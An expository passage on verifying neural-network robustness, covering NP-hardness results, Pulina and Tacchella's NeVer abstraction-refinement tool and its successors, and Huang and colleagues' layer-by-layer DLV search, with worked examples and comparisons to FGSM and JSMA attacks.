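Proving robustness means showing that a query for a counterexample is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which is a *co-NP-complete* problem. A counterexample is a short certificate that a network is not robust, but researchers know of no certificate of robustness that is always short. A proof of robustness may have to deal with exponentially many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

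### How simple a hard network can be

The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the two-clause formula, Sälzer and Lange's construction gives the output

$$B = |x_1 - \tfrac12| + |x_2 - \tfrac12| + |x_3 - \tfrac12| - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has eight. For inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 1.5, and reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1. At those points, each false clause subtracts 1. So $B$ equals 1.5 at the assignments that satisfy the formula and is lower everywhere else.

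The same network gives a pointwise robustness query. Suppose a classifier has two classes, one with score $B$ and the other with constant score $A = 1.5$. At $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, $B$ is 0, so the label is A. The allowed inputs are those within L∞ distance $\delta = 0.5$ of that point. The query counts a tie as a failure, and $B$ can match $A$ at an allowed input only if the formula is satisfiable. Checking pointwise robustness is therefore also NP-hard, even for a single hidden layer.

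Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is limited to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. This holds for any choice of the two nonzero numbers.

Having few inputs limits the number of patterns. With $n$ ReLUs in one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs $d$, the number grows roughly as $n^d$, which is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent rises with every extra input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related problem, deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere, is *W[1]-hard* in the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks. Under a standard assumption, this means that no algorithm can keep the exponent in its running time fixed as the number of inputs grows.

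### Approximating the robust radius

Even approximating the robust radius $\rho$ can be hard. Suppose an algorithm returns a distance $r$ and guarantees that no adversarial example lies within it. Its approximation ratio is $\rho / r$, and a ratio closer to 1 is better. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of $0.99 \ln n$ for the L1 radius of every ReLU network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the ratio grows with $n$ and does not set a precise limit for any one size.

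The proof uses *set cover*, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain every element. The network has one input for each of the $d$ sets, and all inputs start at 0. A set counts as selected when its input rises above $1 - 1/d$. The output becomes positive, which changes the label, only when the selected sets together contain every element.

For the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, the smallest cover consists of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. The inputs for these two sets must each rise above $2/3$, so the L1 radius is $4/3$. In general, the radius is the size of the smallest cover times $1 - 1/d$. A good approximation of the radius would therefore give an equally good approximation of the smallest cover's size, but earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this ratio for set cover unless P = NP.

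The theorem does not cover the L∞ radius. The proof also counts the maximum or minimum of many values as a single node. Building these operations from ReLUs takes more nodes, so the constant 0.99 may be too high for a ReLU-only network. The unavoidable ratio still grows in proportion to $\ln n$.

### What remains possible

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time for all ReLU networks. But this result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas, which look nothing like trained classifiers. Perhaps the hard cases depend on exact relationships among the weights that a little random noise would destroy.

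Soltanalian (2026) argues against this explanation in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The proof uses formulas with $m$ clauses in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The corresponding network's maximum output is at least $m/60$ above a threshold in one case and at least $m/60$ below it in the other.

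Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias shifts the output by at most about $0.009m$ on average, roughly half that margin. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. Noise of this size therefore does not make exact verification fast for every network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. However, the theorem concerns networks that an adversary chose before the noise was added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

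A verifier can therefore be sound and complete and still finish quickly on many of the networks people use. Reluplex is one such verifier, and it splits on a ReLU only when other steps fail to settle it. Weng and colleagues instead give up completeness, using a relaxation to compute distances that are certainly safe but may be smaller than the robust radius. On small networks, the true radius was two to three times the distance they certified, but no theorem guarantees that ratio for other networks.

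## How did Pulina and Tacchella verify a network by abstraction and refinement?

Eight years before Weng and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella also gave up exact answers, but included a way to recover precision. Their tool NeVer (Neural networks Verifier) covers each sigmoid curve with a row of boxes and shrinks them after each false alarm.

### Outputs within fixed bounds

The method applies to a *multi-layer perceptron*, an older name for a fully connected feed-forward network, with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and a single output. For an input $x$ with $n$ coordinates and a hidden layer of $m$ neurons, the output is

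$$\nu(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\sigma(y_j) + d, \qquad y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}x_i + b_j,$$

where the $a_{ji}$ and $c_j$ are weights and the $b_j$ and $d$ are biases. The output is a quantity such as a position or a drug dose, so there are no classes or labels. Each input coordinate can take any value in a fixed interval, and the network is *safe* if $\nu(x)$ stays between two thresholds, $l$ and $h$, for all of these inputs. Leofante and colleagues class this as a global property, because it covers the whole input domain and not just the neighbourhood of one input.

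The exponential in the sigmoid $\sigma$ is the obstacle, because theories that include such functions are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula in them. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replace the sigmoid with linear constraints.

### Boxes around the sigmoid

The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most $p/4$ over any distance $p$. NeVer divides the horizontal axis into cells of width $p$, starting at the multiples of $p$. In the cell that starts at $k$, it allows the neuron's output to take any value from $\sigma(k)$ to $\sigma(k) + p/4$. At the far left, where the sigmoid is below $p/4$, NeVer allows any output from 0 to $p/4$, and at the far right it allows any output from $1 - p/4$ to 1.

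With $p = 0.25$, one cell runs from 0.75 to 1. The sigmoid rises from 0.679 to 0.731 in that cell, and the box extends slightly higher, to 0.742. The fit is much worse where the curve is flat. Between 4 and 4.25, the sigmoid rises only from 0.982 to 0.986, but the box runs from 0.9375 to 1.

Each neuron now gives the solver a choice among cells, with linear bounds in each cell. SMT solvers accept this mixture of logic and linear arithmetic, and NeVer passes the problem to one named HySAT.

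A proof about this abstract model also holds for the real network. For any input, the sums $y_j$ are the same in both, and each true value $\sigma(y_j)$ lies inside its box. Multiplying each box by its $c_j$ (which swaps the box's ends if $c_j$ is negative) and adding the results keeps the true value inside, so the real output is always among the outputs that the model allows for that input. If the model allows no output outside the thresholds, the real network cannot produce one either.

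The converse fails, because the model also allows outputs that the real network never produces. A violation that exists only among these extra outputs is a *spurious counterexample*. At any single input, the allowed outputs differ from the real one by at most

$$\frac{p}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |c_j|,$$

so the gap shrinks in proportion to $p$.

### Check, test, refine

NeVer first trains a network on the examples it receives, then repeats four steps:

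1. Build the abstract model for the current $p$.
2. Run HySAT to look for an input at which the model allows an output outside the thresholds. If HySAT proves that there is none, report that the network is safe and stop.
3. Otherwise, HySAT returns an interval for each input coordinate. Take the midpoints and run the real network on them. If its output is outside the thresholds, report that the network is unsafe and stop.
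4. If the real output is within the thresholds, divide $p$ by a fixed number $r$ greater than 1 and return to step 1.

This resembles *counterexample-guided* abstraction refinement, an established technique in software and hardware verification that uses the spurious counterexample to choose which part of the model to refine. In NeVer, a spurious counterexample triggers refinement, but the cells shrink at the same rate for every neuron, regardless of which box caused it. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method *counterexample-triggered*.

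A smaller $p$ does not always give a tighter box, though Pulina and Tacchella state that it does. It does when the new cells fit evenly inside the old ones, as they do when $p$ is halved, but the experiments divide $p$ by 1.1, which shifts the cell boundaries. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.4545, the upper limit for a neuron with $y_j = 0.47$ rises from 0.625 to about 0.725, because 0.47 now lies in a cell that starts at 0.4545 instead of 0. One round of refinement can therefore make part of the model coarser, but a "safe" verdict remains sound because each set of boxes covers the curve on its own.

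The method is sound but not complete, because the loop may never end. If every real output stays clear of the thresholds by some positive distance, a small enough $p$ is certain to prove safety. But if the highest real output equals $h$ exactly, the model's output can exceed $h$ at every $p$ even though the real network's never does, so the loop can run forever. The loop can also keep missing a real violation, since step 3 tests only one point in the box that HySAT returns.

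### A worked example

Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which computes

$$y = \sigma(x) - \sigma(x/2).$$

The requirement is $y \le 0.18$. The real output rises steadily with $x$ and reaches its maximum at $x = 1$, where it equals $0.731 - 0.622 = 0.109$, so the network is safe. To prove this with boxes, the solver needs the highest value allowed for $\sigma(x)$ and the lowest allowed for $\sigma(x/2)$ at the same $x$. With $p$ starting at 1 and $r = 2$, the loop takes three rounds:

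| $p$ | Where the model allows most | Highest $\sigma(x)$ | Lowest $\sigma(x/2)$ | Highest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x = 1$ | 0.981 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 0.5 | $0.5 \le x < 1$ | 0.747 | 0.500 | 0.247 |
| 0.25 | $0.75 \le x < 1$ | 0.7417 | 0.5622 | 0.1795 |

In the first round, the point $x = 1$ starts a new cell, so its box extends from 0.731 to 0.981. The solver reports a violation there, but the real output is 0.109, so NeVer halves $p$. In the second round, the solver might return an interval with midpoint 0.75, where the real output is about 0.087, so this is also a false alarm. In the third round, the model's output is at most 0.1795, just below the limit, so the proof succeeds.

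With a requirement of $y \le 0.1$, the network would be unsafe, because inputs above about 0.9 violate the requirement. If the solver again returned an interval with midpoint 0.75, NeVer would treat the alarm as spurious and keep refining, even though there is a real counterexample nearby.

The table evaluates the model at single inputs, but the safety condition printed in the paper also covers every interval of inputs, including the whole domain. Over the interval from 0 to 1, $\sigma(x)$ can be as high as 0.731 and $\sigma(x/2)$ as low as 0.5, and interval arithmetic ignores that both depend on the same $x$. Read literally, the condition would therefore allow $y$ to reach at least 0.231 at every $p$, and no refinement could prove the bound of 0.18. Checking single inputs is enough for soundness because every real input is a single input.

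### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a neural network that models the PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm. The network has three hidden neurons and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. A simulator supplied 141 training examples, all with the tip between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range the researchers considered safe.

By ordinary standards the network was accurate. The researchers trained it repeatedly, leaving out one example each time and predicting that example. The root mean squared error was 0.024 m and the largest error 0.123 m. They then looked for the narrowest symmetric range that NeVer could prove, starting with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1.1$:

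| Range (m) | Verdict | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The narrowest range proven safe is 64% wider than the intended one. Refinement took the most rounds in the two cases closest to the boundary between ranges that were proven safe and ranges that were not. At ±0.575, $p$ had to fall to about 0.19 before the model was precise enough, while the original cells were small enough at ±0.600.

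Starting with small cells would have wasted time, because the coarsest model already proved the property for the range ±0.650. On that range, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds at $p = 0.5$, 30 seconds at $p = 0.05$ and about 27 hours at $p = 0.005$. Its encoding grew from 599 to 50,774 variables and from 2,501 to 443,400 logical clauses. At $p = 0.5$, each neuron has 10 boxes, so three neurons allow at most 1,000 combinations. At $p = 0.005$, each has about 2,700 boxes, and the maximum rises to roughly $2 \times 10^{10}$ combinations, although the solver can rule out many of them together.

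Lindsey Kuper, in the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, finds the property a little dull, because a programmer could clamp the output to the permitted range. Clamping would guarantee the range, but it would also hide that the network had made a bad prediction, which the operator might want to know before installing the network. Kuper also points out that the tip's position follows from the joint angles by ordinary geometry, so this task did not need a neural network. The case study is better evidence that the procedure works than that the result was needed.

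### Repairing a network with its false alarms

A spurious counterexample is an input on which a slightly less precise version of the network would fail. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that the real network was also weak on such inputs, and that training on them would help.

The first spurious counterexample from the ±0.575 check supports this. The real network placed the tip at 0.484 m and the simulator at 0.17 m, so the error was more than twice the largest in the leave-one-out test. The counterexample counted as spurious only because 0.484 is inside ±0.575. The researchers added this input to the training set with the simulator's answer and trained a new network, which NeVer proved safe within ±0.4. For comparison, they trained ten networks, each with one extra input chosen at random. The narrowest provable limits for these networks ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6.

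They repeated the procedure with a second spurious counterexample, and the new range was ±0.355, almost the intended one. Ten more networks, trained with random examples added, had ranges between ±0.4 and ±0.56. The two counterexamples thus narrowed the range more than random examples did, but the experiment covers only one robot arm and one very small network, and Pulina and Tacchella offer no theoretical explanation. In some cases, adding an example and retraining made a previously proven range impossible to confirm. Retraining produces a different network, so proofs about the old one do not transfer.

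This manual repair needs a simulator that gives the right answer. Usually no such simulator exists, so NeVer also has an automatic version that uses the current network's own output as the label. Each time it finds a spurious counterexample, it adds the input and this output to the training set, retrains the network and reduces $p$. This produced a network provably safe within ±0.450 after 3 rounds and 3.11 seconds. With retraining alone and $p$ fixed at 0.5, reaching the same range took 36 rounds and 59 seconds.

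The automatic labels are a weakness because they can be badly wrong, as the example of 0.484 m against 0.17 m shows. Training on them never pushes the network to violate the thresholds under test, since a spurious counterexample by definition has a real output inside those thresholds. But Pulina and Tacchella do not report prediction errors for the repaired networks, so narrowing their ranges may have reduced their accuracy. Repeated retraining also becomes slow for larger networks. The original robot-arm network took 0.64 seconds to train, whereas Kuper notes that networks for large image collections can take days or weeks.

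### Can the method verify a label?

Kuper doubts that the 2010 property suits classifiers, since "between −0.35 and 0.35" makes sense for a position but not for the answer to "Is this a picture of a pizza?". It can in fact express pointwise robustness for a classifier with one hidden layer, although Pulina and Tacchella do not use it that way. Suppose class $c$ is the original label and $k$ is a rival, with output weights $c_{cj}$ and $c_{kj}$ and output biases $d_c$ and $d_k$. The margin between them is

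$$s_c - s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (c_{cj} - c_{kj})\,\sigma(y_j) + (d_c - d_k).$$

The margin has the same form as the output $\nu(x)$ above, so it is itself the output of a single-output network. To verify the label, we shrink the input intervals to the perturbation region, an L∞ box. We set the lower threshold slightly above 0, so that ties count as failures, and the upper threshold above any value the margin can reach. Passing one such check for each rival class proves pointwise robustness.

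The worked example contains a proof of this kind. Let class A have the score $0.18 + \sigma(x/2)$ and class B the score $\sigma(x)$. The classifier chooses A whenever $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x/2)$ is below 0.18. The last row of the table shows that this difference is at most 0.1795 for every $x$ from 0 to 1, so the classifier is pointwise robust at $x = 0.5$ with $\delta = 0.5$.

The practical limit was network size. In *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the SMT solvers of the time on problems of this kind and described the problems as an "outstanding challenge". The solvers did not scale beyond about 20 hidden neurons. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that the early networks had only tens of activation functions and that the encoding hardly scales to modern networks.

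The 2012 paper also introduced properties that apply near particular inputs. Kuper, who read it only briefly and is tentative about the details, describes *local safety* as requiring that an input close to a training example produce an output close to that example's output. Like pointwise robustness, this property concerns a region around one point, but it limits how far the output can move, whereas pointwise robustness only requires the label to stay the same. If two scores change from (1, 0) to (10, 0), the label stays the same although one score has moved by 9. A limit on the scores that is tight enough compared with the margin also fixes the label, as with global robustness.

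On Kuper's reading, local safety also differs from pointwise robustness because it compares the network's output with the one recorded for a training example. A proof of local safety would therefore also show that the network is approximately right at that example, which a proof of pointwise robustness would not.

### Merging neurons

Later researchers kept the abstraction-refinement loop but changed what they abstract. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher and colleagues (2020) replace the whole network with a smaller one whose output over-approximates the original's. If the property holds for the smaller network, it also holds for the original.

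Merging neurons is one way to build such a network. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

For each input, keep the larger of the two incoming weights, and add up the outgoing weights. The merged network is

$$h = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad y' = 3h.$$

Because the inputs are never negative, $h$ is at least as large as both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so $y'$ is at least as large as $y$. The highest value of $y'$ is 15, which proves a requirement such as $y \le 20$ with one ReLU instead of two. For $y \le 10$, the merged network gives a false alarm at $(1, 1)$, where $y'$ is 15 but $y$ is 6. Splitting the merged neuron back into two removes the false alarm.

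Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to guide the refinement. They ran the method on top of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and report that it significantly improved Marabou's performance. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) proposes another version aimed at exact verdicts on larger networks. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) applies the idea to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

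*Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* cites Pulina and Tacchella's work as a forerunner and keeps the idea of approximating the activation function in pieces. But it drops the refinement loop and replaces the SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming, which extends linear programming with integer variables. This encoding represents ReLUs without approximation, so refinement would matter only for curved functions such as the sigmoid.

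SMT solvers have since improved, but sigmoids are still difficult for them. Scheibler and colleagues (2015) applied iSAT3, a successor to HySAT, to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Leofante and colleagues judge that this approach has essentially the same limitations as the 2012 work. More recently, in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina tested current solvers on networks trained with sensor data from an electric motor. The solvers that handle functions such as the sigmoid directly could verify these networks only to a limited extent.

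### From NeVer to NeVer2

Pulina, Tacchella and their colleagues eventually rebuilt the tool for deep networks. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) described an early prototype, and the verification library pyNeVer followed a year later. pyNeVer carries a *polytope*, a flat-sided set of possible values, through the network instead of assigning each neuron a box. When a ReLU could be active or inactive, pyNeVer either splits the polytope into two exact cases or avoids the split with a relaxation that encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle. The user can make this choice separately for each neuron, which the single parameter $p$ of 2010 did not allow.

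Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella tested this in the paper that introduced *pyNeVer*, using collision-avoidance networks from the family that Katz and colleagues verified. They selected nine queries in which the property held but relaxing every ReLU could not prove it. Splitting every undecided ReLU proved all nine in a combined 1,422 seconds. A mixed strategy that gave exact treatment to at most one neuron per layer proved seven in 148 seconds. The rule for choosing that neuron was deliberately simple, so treating a few well-chosen neurons exactly can evidently replace much of the splitting.

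ERAN, another verifier, proved all nine queries in 190 seconds in one of its exact modes, and eight in 158 seconds with a relaxation. Marabou also proved all nine but took about 17,000 seconds. Because the researchers chose queries that pyNeVer had failed to prove, these totals cannot be used to rank the tools in general.

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, then tried the guided refinement that NeVer had left out. Their procedure first relaxes every ReLU. If the resulting output set overlaps the unsafe region, it picks a point in the overlap and searches for an input that produces roughly that output. If that input is not a real counterexample, the procedure ranks the neurons by the area of their triangles and how much each contributes to the output at that input, then refines the highest-ranked ones and runs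 the analysis once more. In the experiments, this did not improve on the earlier method. Knowing where a false alarm occurred does not necessarily reveal which approximation caused it, and the search for a matching input adds work.

*NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024), the most recent evaluation, covers a version with a graphical interface for people with no background in verification. The tool accepts ReLU and sigmoid networks and lets users specify pointwise robustness directly. In most cases, it was slower than α,β-CROWN, which had won the three preceding verification competitions. NeVer2 was faster than NNV, which uses similar algorithms, and completed some tasks that neither of the other tools could.

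## How does the method of Huang et al. search layer by layer?

Huang and colleagues leave the network unchanged but replace the infinitely many points in the perturbation region with a finite set, which they search exhaustively. This method can miss a counterexample, whereas NeVer, which checks a simplified model of the network, produces false alarms. To reduce the risk of a miss, Huang and colleagues' tool DLV (Deep Learning Verification) repeats the search with finer steps in deeper layers. DLV ran on image classifiers with millions of weights, far more than the early SMT encodings could handle.

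### Regions and manipulations

The *activation* of an input $x$ in layer $k$, written $\alpha_{x,k}$, is the list of values that $x$ produces in that layer. In layer 0, it is the input itself. A region $\eta_k$ surrounds this activation. In layer 0, the region is the perturbation region, and in a hidden layer it is a box of hidden values. The network $N$ is *safe* at $x$ for this region, written $N, \eta_k \models x$, if every activation in $\eta_k$ leads to the same label as $x$. In layer 0, safety is the same as pointwise robustness.

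The method assumes that a human observer would give everything in the region the same label as $x$. Anyone can check this for images by looking at them, but there is no direct test in deeper layers, where the region is a box of hidden values.

A *manipulation* is a step from one activation to another, formally a function $\delta_k$ from the possible activations of layer $k$ to themselves. Huang and colleagues have in mind changes such as scratches, bad camera angles and weather, and the user can choose them. DLV's automatic version is simpler. It selects some of the layer's values, called *dimensions*, and moves each of them up, down or not at all by a fixed span $s_p$:

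$$\delta(\alpha)(p) = \alpha(p) + d(p)\,s_p, \qquad d(p) \in \{-1, 0, +1\},$$

where at least one $d(p)$ is not 0. Two dimensions allow $3^2 - 1 = 8$ manipulations. With 150 dimensions, the number is about $4 \times 10^{71}$.

Each manipulation also defines a box with the start and end of the step at opposite corners. A set of manipulations is *valid* at an activation if their boxes together surround that activation on all sides.

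### Ladders and minimal manipulations

A *ladder* is a sequence of activations that starts at the original activation, with each later one produced by applying a valid manipulation to the one before it. No activation repeats, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. A set of ladders is *complete* if it branches into every valid manipulation at every activation. It is *covering* if the boxes along its ladders fill the whole region.

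DLV compares the labels of neighbouring rungs. Let $\mathrm{diff}(\alpha, \beta)$ be 0 if two activations lead to the same label and 1 if they do not. The *variation* of the region is the largest number of label changes along any ladder,

$$V = \sup_{\text{ladders}} \sum_t \mathrm{diff}(\alpha_t, \alpha_{t+1}).$$

If $V = 0$, the region is a *0-variation*. If the set of ladders is also complete and covering, the network is safe *with respect to the manipulations* $\Delta_k$, written $N, \eta_k, \Delta_k \models x$.

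This kind of safety applies only to the rungs. For example, a classifier with one input and two labels, A and B, might score A above B by $|x - 0.5| - 0.1$, so that it outputs B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A elsewhere. The original input is 0 and the region runs from −1 to 1. With a span of 1, the ladders are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and every rung gets the label A. The boxes cover the region and the variation is 0, yet 0.5 is an adversarial example. With a span of 0.5, the upward ladder is $(0, 0.5, 1)$, with labels A, B, A, and the variation is 2.

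*Minimal* manipulations rule out such gaps. A manipulation from $\alpha$ to $\delta(\alpha)$ is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller steps at a point $\beta$ in its box whose label differs from the labels of both $\alpha$ and $\delta(\alpha)$. In the example, the step from 0 to 1 is not minimal because 0.5 lies in between and its label differs from those at both ends. The step from 0 to 0.5 is minimal because every point on the way has the label A or B, and these are the labels at its ends.

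Two theorems connect the two kinds of safety:

- Theorem 1: if $N, \eta_k \models x$, then $N, \eta_k, \Delta_k \models x$ for any set of manipulations. A label change between rungs therefore proves that the region is not safe.
- Theorem 2: if $N, \eta_k, \Delta_k \models x$ and the manipulations are minimal, then $N, \eta_k \models x$. If the search finds no label change, there is none anywhere in the region.

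Huang and colleagues call Theorem 2 a completeness result because they regard the method as a search for adversarial examples. For a verifier meant to prove robustness, the theorem is the soundness result because it rules out false "safe" verdicts.

Theorem 2 is true, but its condition already includes most of its conclusion. When both ends of a step have the same label, minimality means that every point in the box has that label too. Checking this for one box is itself a robustness query, so the difficulty of the original query remains, now in choosing the manipulations.

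### From one layer to the next

Huang and colleagues search hidden layers because deep networks are thought to turn images, layer by layer, into a form in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. A small set of hidden values may therefore capture a meaningful feature spread over many pixels.

For a verdict in layer $k$ to say anything about layer $k-1$, the regions have to match. If $\psi_k$ maps activations of layer $k$ back to layer $k-1$, the condition is

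$$\eta_{k-1} \subseteq \psi_k(\eta_k),$$

so the deeper region covers at least everything in the earlier one. The manipulations have to match as well. A manipulation in layer $k-1$ is *refinable* in layer $k$ if a sequence of manipulations there leads to the same result. By Theorem 3, if the manipulations $\Delta_k$ refine all of $\Delta_{k-1}$ in this way, a network that is safe with respect to $\Delta_k$ in the deeper layer is also safe with respect to $\Delta_{k-1}$ in the layer before it.

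The search starts in a layer chosen by the user and repeats these steps:

1. Choose the region. In the starting layer, DLV selects the values furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that changes to extreme values are more likely to change the label. In each later layer, it looks at the neurons that depend on an already selected value and takes the one furthest from the average. It then enlarges the box until it covers the previous region.
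2. Choose spans small enough for the new manipulations to refine the previous ones.
3. Follow the ladders and compare labels.
4. If no label changes, report that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and continue with the next layer until the output layer.
5. If a label changes, map the activation back to the input layer, return the resulting input as an adversarial example and stop.

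DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, for several of these steps. Matching one layer to the next requires formulas with both "for all" and "there exists", because for every activation in the earlier region and every manipulation of it, there must exist a sequence of steps in the new layer. Checking for label changes within a layer doesn't require "for all".

DLV also uses Z3 to map activations back to inputs. It can invert a sigmoid directly, but an inactive ReLU returns 0 for every negative input, so its output does not determine its input. Z3 therefore searches for suitable values one layer at a time, within each layer's region. Any solution is enough, because inputs that produce the same activation in layer $k$ get the same label. If there is no solution, no allowed input produces the activation, and DLV discards it. Such an activation resembles the spurious counterexamples of Pulina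 and Tacchella, except that it comes from the real network.

### The example at (3.59, 1.11)

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. It has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and it classifies more than 99% of points correctly. The original input is $(3.59, 1.11)$, and each coordinate may change by up to 1, so the region is

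$$[2.59, 4.59] \times [0.11, 2.11].$$

With a span of 1, there are nine points to check in the input layer: the original and the results of the eight manipulations. All nine get the same label, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the curve crosses the region, and the points in the region beyond it get the other label.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects neurons 17 and 19. It lets their values vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction, which is enough to cover the original region, and chooses finer manipulations. When it maps the resulting points back to the plane, one of them has the other label, so it is an adversarial example that was not among the nine earlier points.

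Searching the input layer in steps of 0.1 would have needed only $21 \times 21 = 441$ runs of the network and would probably have found the far side of the curve too, so the hidden layer was not essential here. Searching hidden layers is meant for images, where no such grid is possible. The example also shows that an early "safe" is unreliable, because a user who had stopped after the input layer would have accepted a false verdict.

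### Shortcuts for large networks

Searching every combination of values for even 150 hidden dimensions is impossible, so DLV divides the selected dimensions into small groups, called *features*, that it treats as independent. In the image experiments, each feature has five dimensions. With three possible values per dimension, one feature has $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Dividing 150 dimensions into 30 features therefore gives $30 \times 243 = 7{,}290$ combinations instead of $3^{150}$.

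The saving depends on the features being independent. Suppose the label changes only if one value rises while another falls. If the two values belong to different features, searching either feature won't find the change unless the other value has already moved.

The user can choose how DLV combines features. *Single-path search* manipulates them in one fixed order, starting with the most prominent. *Multi-path search* tries different orders, which takes longer but can find adversarial examples closer to the original. DLV implements it with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples branches at random and returns more often to the promising ones. The search is certain to find the best result only with unlimited sampling.

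DLV also relaxes the refinement between layers, because exact refinement tended to produce spans so small that the search took unacceptably long. A sequence of steps no longer has to reach the result of the earlier manipulation exactly. That result only has to lie in the box between two successive steps that are no farther apart than a chosen precision. The precision was 0.1 in the two-dimensional example and 1.0 in the image experiments, where the span was also 1.0.

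### Results on image classifiers

The researchers ran all their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Their MNIST network has 600,810 weights and biases and is over 99% accurate. DLV started in the first hidden layer, selected at most 150 of its 21,632 values and changed each by up to 1. For most images it found a label change after altering fewer than 100 values, and for some after fewer than 30. A search took up to several minutes.

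With at most 40 dimensions, DLV also searched every layer up to the output on some images without finding a misclassification, and it reported those images safe. These results cover changes, in steps of 1, to 40 first-layer values, which are 0.2% of the total.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, the limit was 500 dimensions, and finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. For one photograph of a car, the label stayed the same as the number of dimensions rose from 25 to 125, but changed to "truck" at 145. People could see the changes to these images, though Huang and colleagues think the original labels still applied.

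The largest network tested was VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and 1,000 classes. DLV started in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 values, and selected up to 20,000 of them. It changed the classification of one street sign to "birdhouse" by altering 6,346 values. It found no adversarial example for another street sign and reported it safe for 20,000 dimensions. Those dimensions allow about $10^{9542}$ combinations, too many to check individually, so that result depends entirely on the features being independent.

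In a test on German traffic signs, multi-path search took about 20 minutes to find an altered image of a stop sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. It took seconds to find an altered image of an 80 speed limit sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks on 500 random MNIST images. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) is the one-step attack behind the panda example, and its parameter $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel. The *Jacobian saliency map algorithm* (JSMA) finds the pixels that most affect the score of a chosen wrong class and changes them. DLV used single-path search in the first hidden layer.

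| Method and setting | Success rate | Average L1 distance | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, step 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
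| JSMA, step 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

These distances seem to be averages per pixel. If so, an L1 distance of 0.02 is equivalent to changing about 16 of the 784 pixels from black to white. They cannot be the plain norms defined earlier, because the L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm.

At success rates near 100%, JSMA made the smallest changes on average, followed by DLV and then FGSM. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image, and JSMA took about ten minutes but attacked all ten classes in that time. On one image of a 7, however, multi-path search found a closer adversarial example than JSMA did (an L2 distance of 0.14 against 0.17).

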